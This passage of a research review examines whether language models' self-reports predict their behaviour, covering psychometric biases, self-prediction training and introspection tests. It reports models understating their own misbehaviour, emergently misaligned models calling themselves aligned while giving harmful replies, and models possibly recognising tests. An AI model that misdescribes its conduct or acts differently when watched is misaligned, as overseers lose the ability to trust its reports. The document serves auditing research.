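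To separate this bias from a real trait, the auditor needs statements that point in opposite directions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give the arithmetic. Let $F$ be a model's average answer to statements such as "I worry about things", and $R$ its average answer to opposite statements such as "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5 with midpoint $m = 3$,

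$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m.$$

A model that answers 4 and 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 and 4 has a trait score of 3, which is neutral, and a bias of +1. If the questionnaire contained only statements about worrying, the two models would look equally anxious.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality test that 20,993 people had also taken. People who agreed more with one set of statements agreed less with the opposite set. For anxiety-related statements, the correlation between agreement with the two sets was −0.82 among people but +0.68 among models, so models that agreed more with one set also agreed more with its opposite. If $\rho$ is this correlation, the share of the variation that comes from bias (a tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content) is $(1+\rho)/2$, or 9% for people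 and 84% for models. Across all five traits in the test, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

These shares describe differences between models, so if post-training had given all the models a similar personality, even a modest bias could explain most of the remaining differences. Some biases were extreme, though, and five small or mid-sized open models gave the same number for every statement. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half the average bias of the open ones, but more than twice that of the average person.

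The bias can also make a bad questionnaire look good. Researchers often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether answers to different items rise and fall together, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. If all the statements point the same way, models that agree with everything to different degrees will produce a high alpha. On such questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues found alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a real trait. When half the statements were reversed, the consistency fell to about zero. Reversing the answer options for the whole questionnaire did not remove this pattern, so an auditor can't use that check in place of reversed statements.

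### Stable profiles and missing answers

A bias of this kind can be stable, so repeating a questionnaire will not expose it. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires (157 items) five times in Chinese and five times in English. The answers were repeatable enough that a program trained on the other runs could identify the model behind a new run about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When the program was trained on one language and tested on the other, its accuracy was at best 73–78%. Changing the language raised some trait scores and lowered others. Some answers also changed with a second version of the instructions, but the researchers used it two months later, so changes to the models may have contributed.

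The models failed to give a valid answer to 17% of items in English and 9% in Chinese, mostly items about emotions, sociability or group loyalty. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures understate how often models declined, because the researchers asked up to five times and kept the first valid answer. A model that declined half the time would be recorded as not answering in only $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of cases. Auditors should keep every attempt so that they can measure how often a model declines.

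Shao and colleagues did not establish whether the profiles predict behaviour, and they leave that question to future work. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, and it treats behavioural checks as outside its scope.

### Self-ratings and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then compared the models' answers with their behavior in tasks from psychology experiments, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in human studies, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The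 largest models did somewhat better, but only one of them, Qwen3-235B, was clearly above chance.

One explanation is that human traits don't suit language models. If so, a questionnaire about how models actually differ should do better. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. He put each item to 25 models 30 times and grouped the answers into five traits. To measure behaviour, he gave the models 20 everyday prompts, five times each, and had 151 people rate 300 of the 2,500 replies.

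The self-reports were very stable, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every trait. But the ratings of behaviour were less reliable, which limits how high the correlation between the two can be. If $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the self-reports and $r_{yy}$ that of the ratings, the ceiling is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}.$$

The table treats the self-reports as perfectly reliable, which is nearly true here.

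| Trait | Reliability of ratings | Ceiling | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 0.56 | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Only verbosity came close to matching, at 71% of its ceiling. Even that result is uncertain, because with only 25 models the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose also didn't clearly write more words (0.12). Contreras suggests that the self-report tracks unrequested extras rather than length.

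Guardedness provides the strongest evidence of a gap between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings, because raters saw the most consistent differences between models on this trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, yet people rated it slightly more guarded. Question format also mattered, since the models ranked in an unrelated order when Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four options.

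An auditor who used other models to rate the replies could have missed part of this gap. For responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three AI judges, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant, but it is a reason to have people check some of the ratings.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, linked the questions more closely to the behaviour. They turned statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into claims about the advice a model would give. They then built scenarios from each claim, with one option that fits it and one that goes against it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cut-price trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. Grok 4 advised booking it, while all the people consulted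 preferred to wait.

When comparing the models' advice with their self-ratings, the researchers left out scenarios where people largely agreed. A model that generally advises seeing the other person's side may have good reason not to in a particular case, and this wouldn't make its self-rating wrong. In the remaining scenarios, most of the 25 models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time, although all had rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness.

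Comparing these two midpoints can mislead, because a model could favour thinking before acting and still recommend quick action in 55% of a set of dilemmas if their details called for it. The models' rankings avoid this problem, but self-ratings often failed to predict those too.

The size of a gap can mislead in the other direction. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, scored 14 models from 1 to 5 on the Big Five, once from a questionnaire and once from decisions in short scenarios. For each run, the gap is the average squared difference between the self-rating $K_i$ and the decision score $D_i$:

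$$G = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(K_i - D_i)^2$$

The gap was 0.45 for people, 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was only 0.19 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, but that model had rated itself between 3.00 and 3.17 on every trait. A model that always chooses the middle of the scale can't be far wrong, but auditors can't learn anything about it from its answers.

Even the direction of the error varies between tests. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), models often reported more emotion-driven impulsiveness than they showed, the opposite of what Taubenfeld and colleagues found for impulsiveness in general. The average gap between self-report and behaviour was 22.7 percentage points. Behaviour was consistent between two halves of the test, with a correlation of 0.93, but it changed depending on whether the model was making its own decision, giving advice or carrying out a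 task. A model may therefore have no single level of impulsiveness for a self-report to match.

Claims about working habits are easier to check. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks and sorted their behaviour along 23 dimensions, such as whether the agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both or never. When asked how they typically work, the models gave answers that matched their most common behaviour on roughly half the dimensions. This may well be better than guessing, but an auditor wouldn't know which half to trust without watching the model work.

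Longer self-descriptions have a similar weakness. In *The Quine Test* (2026), a model's description of itself did not help another model reproduce the first model's choices, but a list of its actual answers did.

### When self-reports predict behaviour

Most of the team behind *The Personality Illusion* later asked whether their first test had been too hard (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*). Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, compared with about 0.47 for stated intentions about one specific action. The team therefore compared Big Five questions with questions about the task itself. A general question might be whether the model sees itself as cautious, and a specific one whether it intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

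The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks, running each model under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and instructions. The correlations show whether, for instance, a model took more risks under the conditions in which it had said it would. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in half the tests and in separate conversations in the other half. The last column of the table compares a model's behaviour between these two set-ups.

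| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving honest confidence ratings | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Making stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, specific questions predicted the first three kinds of behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of 0.40. Big Five questions reached at most 0.07 on these tasks. So self-reports can be informative, and earlier studies failed partly because they asked about the wrong thing.

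The effect of the shared conversation is harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked about an approach tend to adopt it without being told to. This explains the results when users stated an opinion. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in both set-ups, but their behaviour changed once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Yang and colleagues produced a similar effect on purpose by having models name their personality traits and plan a consistent response before deciding, which reduced the average gap by 21%.

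Users won't give a model a questionnaire before they talk to it, so an auditor who wants to know how it will treat them should ask in one conversation and test in another. With separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Most of the correlation survived for honest confidence ratings, though, so specific questions can be useful even across conversations.

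In both set-ups, the more firmly a model said it would avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. These self-reports were wrong, but an auditor who had measured the relationship could still use them, by treating a firmer claim as a sign of more bias.

These results are compatible with Contreras's because the two studies tested different things, and a model could pass either test and fail the other. Contreras asked whether models that call themselves more guarded than others really are more guarded. Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether one model's behaviour changes along with its self-report.

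Giving a model a character to play doesn't close the gap between its self-description and its behaviour. In the later study, it made self-reports more consistent across conversations for most combinations of model and task, but did not restore their link with behaviour. Han and colleagues had already found that models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable but were no more likely to give in to a user's opinion. Yang and colleagues found that 12 of their 14 models followed an assigned personality more closely in questionnaires than in decisions. A company that customises a model's personality could easily change its self-description without much effect on its behaviour.

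### Self-descriptions that come from training

Post-training can make a model's self-description more stable. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training and found that their answers varied 40% less afterward on the Big Five personality traits and 45% less on self-control.

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn to say about their inner life. They built two scales, each running from 0 to 1, from statements that different models answer differently. One covers warmth, enjoyment and a sense of meaning, such as taking pleasure in little things. The other covers distress, loss of control and questionable ambitions, such as wanting power.

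The scales passed strict reliability tests. The researchers wrote three versions of each scale: one with the original statements, one with paraphrases and one with new statements on the same themes. Scores on the same scale had a correlation of 0.84 between versions, compared with 0.27 between the two different scales. Eight months later, the researchers gave the original statements to 41 models again, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the earlier ones.

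The researchers then compared 67 open-weight models before and after post-training. The warmth score rose in 62 of them, and by 0.20 on average across all 67. The distress score barely changed on average, but it changed sharply in some models, falling from 0.47 to 0.08 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Among post-trained models, larger ones had lower distress scores, while size made little difference before post-training. The researchers had not planned this comparison by size. They also had to use different question formats before and after post-training, so some of the changes may come from the format.

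In the 41-model test, the quarter of models that claimed the least distress scored 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. The quarter that claimed the most scored about the same both ways, 0.54 and 0.58. An auditor can measure this difference with text alone, but the difference doesn't show that the denials are false. A calm person would also attribute more distress to other people than to themselves, and so would a model that has no distress to report.

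Training can make a model's answers consistent without making them true because it rewards the wording of a reply. If training examples always answer questions about distress with a denial, the model learns to deny distress whether or not anything inside it resembles distress. The answer stays the same across conversations, paraphrases and months because it doesn't depend on the state it describes. Plisiecki and colleagues treat these self-reports as policies shaped by training, and say that neither high nor low scores are evidence about experience.

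A trained description can also be accurate. A developer could train a model to write short replies and, separately, to call itself concise. Its self-report would be consistent and match its behaviour, even if the model had no access to information about its own habits. Another model might give the same answer because it had read that assistants like it are concise, and a third because it had some internal record of how it tends to write. An auditor with only text can measure how consistent each model's answer is and how well it matches the model's replies. More samples would make these measurements more precise, but all three models could still get the same scores.

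## Is a model's description of its behaviour about that model or about AI in general?

A model that calls itself concise may be right only because most AI assistants are concise. Similarly, a model can predict that it will fail a task because the task is hard for every model. Suppose an auditor asks a model whether it gives in to insistent users more often on moral questions or on arithmetic. The model answers "on moral questions", and testing confirms this. If other models behave the same way, the model could have answered correctly from general knowledge of AI assistants.

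An answer based on general knowledge about AI will miss whatever sets the audited model apart, such as an unusual weakness it picked up in training. These differences are often what the auditor most needs to find.

### Controls that need only text

An auditor can check whether a description is specific to the model by asking both how often the model itself would do something and how often "capable AI agents in general" would do it. If both answers predict the model's behaviour equally well, asking about the model itself has not improved the prediction.

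The auditor can also ask other models the same question about themselves and check whether their answers describe the audited model as well as its own answers do. Song and colleagues used a similar control for models' reports of their temperature setting. A third option is to measure directly how often other models show the behaviour and use their average as the prediction for the audited model.

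To judge any of these predictions, the auditor also needs to know the best possible score. As in Contreras's study, chance in the measurements limits how high a correlation can be. If the true rates vary between situations with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, and measurement adds random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor can expect is

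$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}.$$

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation with behaviour that a self-report can reach. With a true spread of 15 percentage points and an error of 12 points, the ceiling is 0.78, so a self-report that correlates at 0.39 reaches half the maximum.

### Nine tests and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied all these controls to nine tests of behaviour. One measured demographic bias, and another measured accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. Two more used the same exam to measure how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects, and how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. The other five covered lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's rules while acting as its customer-service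 agent, transferring the airline's customers to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail in an invented company.

The researchers ran the tests on six small and mid-sized models and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each of the last three twice, once with reasoning off and once with it set to low, for a total of twelve configurations. An auditor could run the same tests through public APIs, since the method needs only sampled replies and records of the tools a model called.

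Each test has several conditions, such as different exam subjects, and each model has a measured rate of the behaviour in each condition. The models predicted these rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A high correlation means the model's predictions tended to be higher where the behaviour was more common. A model that predicted the same rate everywhere scored zero. The table shows the average correlations.

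| Information given | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about AI in general | Other models asked about themselves | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | – | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | – |

When the models saw only a description of the situation, their self-reports were almost useless. Seeing the exact items raised the correlation between self-reports and behaviour to 0.24, but asking the same question about AI in general did at least as well. Asking about the model itself instead changed the correlation by −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from doing so is probably very small.

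The 0.35 correlation for other models is less damaging than it looks, because it is partly an effect of averaging. It uses the mean of several models' answers, in which individual errors tend to cancel out. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. When models that gave constant answers were excluded, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

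A record of past behaviour helped models predict their own behaviour, but it helped outsiders just as much. The outside analyst in the table, an older model called Claude Sonnet 4, read the same record and made better predictions than the model it described. In a separate check, six models each read the records of all six. They predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of 0.24 and each other's with 0.25.

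The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of other models, with a correlation of 0.53. An auditor who can't test a model in some situation may therefore learn more by testing similar models there than by asking the model what it would do.

The generic question had a different subject from the self-report, but the researchers had also added an introduction and phrased it as a count of agents. To rule out an effect of wording, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person and changed only who the final question was about. On the questions they had used to develop the method, with the exact items in view, the correlation was 0.37 when the final question was about the model itself and 0.38 when it was about a typical assistant.

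### The pushback test

The test of whether models give in to users shows how a self-report can fail. A model answers an exam question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. For each subject, the researchers used 20 questions to measure how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

When asked how often it would give in, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. In the example given, it also answered 0% for a capable AI assistant in general. When it was shown the exact questions, its predictions varied and had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. The average behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's behaviour.

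A model might answer "0%" because it lacks knowledge of its own weakness, or because it was trained not to admit one. Survey researchers use list experiments to measure things people are embarrassed to admit. They give one group a list of harmless items and another group the same list plus one sensitive item, and ask only how many items apply. The difference between the groups' average counts gives the rate for the sensitive item without anyone having to admit to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four of the tests, and the average correlation between the resulting rates and the models' behaviour was zero.

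Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time got one model to stop denying the behaviour on one test, but it did not work on the others. These results suggest that the models mostly lack the information, though Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

### How much there was to know

A failure to describe oneself means little if there is nothing distinctive to describe. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to a model. Let $r_{\text{pool}}$ be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ the noise ceiling. The model-specific share is

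$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

The squared term is the part of the reliable variation that the other models' behaviour predicts. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.60 and $c$ is 0.90, that part is 0.44 and the model-specific share is 0.56.

The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where models mostly do worse on the same subjects, to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. They are rough and depend on which models are compared. They are also upper limits, because a model may differ from others in ways it could never report.

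The highest figure is less informative than it looks, because the final airline test had only seven conditions. When the exact items were shown in that test, the question about the model itself had a correlation of 0.11, compared with −0.09 for the generic question. But the average of other models' answers reached 0.24, so this is not good evidence of self-knowledge.

Demographic bias is a better test case because it had 33 conditions and about three-quarters of the reliable variation was specific to a model. A model's behaviour correlated at 0.26 with its predictions about itself, 0.26 with its predictions about AI in general, and 0.29 with other models' predictions about themselves. Although there was model-specific behaviour to predict, asking models about themselves did not reveal knowledge of it.

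One result points slightly the other way. When models saw the exact items, their self-predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with their behaviour after the researchers controlled for the average behaviour of other models. This could reflect a small amount of self-knowledge, or it could come from details of the items that affect many models but that this group's average missed.

### The flattering bias

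The models answered differently when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves slightly higher.

Part of the reason may be that models tend to state a policy ("I would not") when asked what they would do, but give an estimate when asked about AI in general. In the wording experiment, 72% of answers to the self-report question were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed.

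Explaining the test in more detail could make a model deny the behaviour more strongly. In the test with tempting wrong answers, one Gemini model at first predicted that it would choose the tempting answer 75% of the time. After the researchers explained that this meant choosing the wrong answer to gain points, it predicted 0%.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question because it is less biased, but it isn't more accurate about the size of a rate. Given only a description, the models' average error was 27 points when they answered about AI in general and 25 points when they answered about themselves. The generic errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out, while the self-reports were mostly too low. For example, generic answers overestimated how often the models took tempting wrong answers by 31 points on average, while self-reports were only two points too low. An auditor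 could use the generic question to rank situations by risk, but neither question gives a usable estimate of how often a model will misbehave.

### Larger models and untestable behaviour

The larger models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. On the four tests suited to the comparison, the correlation for their self-reports was 0.02 higher, but the interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is possible. In some cases, the larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general.

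Both configurations of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the invented company, so there was no variation in their behaviour for them to predict. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models would behave as well outside a test, because the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 predictions before scoring the final set of conditions, and nine held exactly as stated. One of the nine was their main claim, that removing the model from the question does not worsen the results.

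### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from specially trained models. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies. A question might give the start of a sentence and ask for the second character of the model's continuation, or give a number sequence and ask whether the model's next number would be even. The model had to answer without written reasoning. The researchers then gave it the original prompt in a separate conversation to see what it would do.

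A second model trained on the same facts about the first serves as a control. If Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o both learn about Llama's replies from the same 30,000 examples, they have the same evidence. Llama can do better than GPT-4o on new kinds of prompt only if it has another source of information about itself or is better suited to learning this task.

Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own behaviour (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o's (36.6%). A difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at around 35% after about 10,000 examples.

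The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without giving it any description of the new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

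Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally compute that word, say "Fuji", and then read off the letter. This would explain why the models did no better than a simple guess when the reply was long, such as when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story.

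The result has several limits. Before the training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. After training, the weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points. Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in to a user or follow a hint, with 74.5% accuracy compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama. This task is the closest to Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test.

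The control is also open to objection because, as *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out, two models with different training data or learning biases may differ in ways unrelated to introspection. Testing in both directions rules out a difference in general ability, but each model might still be poor at imitating the other. The changed-behaviour experiment is harder to explain this way because it involved no second model.

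A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), applied the same control to more natural behaviour and found no advantage. The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

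They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change a reply. Each model learned from data about itself and, separately, from data about the other. Models trained on another model's behaviour predicted it as well as that model did after the same training. Both were small, which may matter given GPT-3.5's poor result. The task also required the models to anticipate how a whole reply would change, and Binder and colleagues had already found that longer replies defeat self-prediction. (Karvonen and colleagues cite one study that did find a self-advantage on the narrower task of predicting the effect of a planted hint.)

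Access to activations did not help either. When Claude Opus 4.8 made the same kind of prediction about two other models, none of the three tools that turn activations into readable descriptions improved on its predictions from the transcript alone. The descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

### Models that can name a trained habit

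General knowledge of AI assistants can't explain every correct self-description. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that showed a habit, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions, without describing it. The models could later describe the habit without any examples in the prompt. One trained to write insecure code said, "The code I write is insecure." Most assistants try to write secure code, so a model that answered from general knowledge would have got this wrong.

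A model's reports about its own behaviour could be useful to an auditor who hasn't seen the training data, but the model can produce them without inspecting its own workings. Training that makes a model behave like a careless programmer may also make it talk like one, including when someone asks about its code.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such self-descriptions follow changes in behaviour. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful much more widely. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across the 15 resulting versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of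 0.79 with their actual harmfulness.

Retraining reversed more than four-fifths of the increase in the models' self-ratings but less than half of the increase in their harmfulness. The trivia training had raised average harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and retraining lowered it to 0.43. The self-ratings rose from about 0.04 to 0.62, then fell to 0.14. An auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair more successful than it was.

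The results were much less encouraging with a different base model, Qwen 2.5 32B. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of it on six kinds of bad example and asked each version whether it was more like a clearly aligned AI system or a clearly misaligned one. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time.

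Yet the last three also produced harmful replies to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions, counting only the worst of ten attempts at each. When the insecure-code version had to pick its own reply out of two, it recognised its harmless replies 97% of the time and its harmful ones only 14% of the time. On a graded scale, these models did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model had rated itself. But an auditor can't know in advance whether training has changed a model's self-description along with its behaviour.

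All of these experiments needed fine-tuning to create the habit, although the questions afterwards used only text. Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to report its habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Introspection Adapters* for behaviour that models had been trained to conceal.

### A small advantage without training

There is some evidence that models know something about themselves without special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an outsider to predict its next one. For example, a model judges from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation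 delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with it, the normalized simulatability gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test whether the explanations held information specific to the model, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by another family's model that had given the same answer. Scores fell in all five model families, by 1.7 points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 points for GPT-5. The intervals excluded zero in every case, even when the replacement came from a stronger model.

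A model's own explanations have a real but small advantage over those written by another model. When another model wrote the explanation, the score for GPT-5 fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so about 88% of the benefit remained. In the other families, 91–95% remained. Most of what the predictor learned could therefore have come from any capable model's explanation of the case.

Even the remaining advantage may not come from a model's knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar found a related effect when they showed models exam questions and asked how a different, named model would do on them. The predictions matched the answering model's own results better (0.28) than those of the model it was asked about (0.21). A model that reads a question also begins to work on it, and its own strengths and weaknesses influence its prediction, whichever model the prediction is about. A model's explanation could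 likewise reflect how it weighs symptoms, even if it has no separate knowledge of how it does so.

### One prompt or many

Most of these results are compatible because the studies tested different tasks. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict one short reply to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models without such training how often they behave in a certain way across many situations. A model could be good at the first task and poor at the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, similarly concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

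Blandfort and Pawar tested this by giving four models the same kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, also with 30,000 examples.

| Model | Accuracy in predicting single replies, before and after training | Correlation between broad self-reports and behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
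| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Training made the models much better at predicting single replies but hardly improved their broad self-reports. The figures measure this gain, not an advantage over other models, so they are not evidence for or against Binder and colleagues' main comparison.

Models trained on broad rates instead learned to predict how often they would answer "yes" to certain kinds of question, but the training also changed how they answered. An auditor who fine-tunes a copy of a model to describe itself may therefore get a better description of the copy, which behaves slightly differently from the original. The improvement in prediction also didn't carry over reliably to other behaviour.

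An auditor hardly needs a model to predict a single reply, because it is easier to send the prompt and read the reply. Binder and colleagues make the same point about their own tasks. A self-description would be most useful for behaviour that is rare, expensive to test or spread over many situations, but the evidence for self-knowledge is weakest for such behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for the difference. While a model processes a single prompt, it computes much of what determines its next words, so training only has to teach it to report information it already has. How often it gives in to users across a whole subject is a pattern over many prompts, which no single computation contains. They present this as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it. In one test, which needs only text, the auditor has the model write its answer to each item and then turn that answer into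 a prediction. If the predictions improve, the model can simulate itself but doesn't do so unless told to. The most direct test is to train a probe on an open-weight model's activations and see whether the probe can predict the model's own rates when the model's replies can't.

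## Can text show that a model is reporting on its own internal states?

A model's report on an internal state, such as a preference or the reason for an answer, has to be both true and grounded in that state. To test this, an auditor needs to know what state the model was in, but prompts and replies reveal little about that. Text is enough to test reports about a few settings and causes. To test other reports, researchers have had to put a known state into a model by fine-tuning it or changing its activations.

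### Reports of temperature

Sampling temperature is a convenient test case because an auditor can often change it through the API without changing the prompt. If a model could detect its temperature, its reports should vary with the setting and not with the topic. In the temperature study by Song and colleagues, the reports instead varied with the style of the text and, to a lesser extent, its topic. Three of the four models reported a high temperature more often after writing about fictional creatures than after writing about elephants.

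Song and colleagues compared the models with outsiders using only sentences written at clearly low temperatures (0.5 or less) or clearly high ones (1.5 or more). A model judged a sentence no more accurately just after writing it than it or another model did in a separate query.

This refutes the claim that these models could report their temperature, but it is weak evidence about other internal states. Temperature acts only on the final logits, so the activations for the same text are identical at 0.2 and 1.8, and the only trace of the setting is in the words already sampled.

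### Hints and stated reasons

In a hint test, the auditor plants a cause for the model's answer in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. The auditor asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again in a new conversation with a hint towards a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the model's stated reasons should mention it. Some models switch answers by chance, so the auditor should repeat the question without the hint as well.

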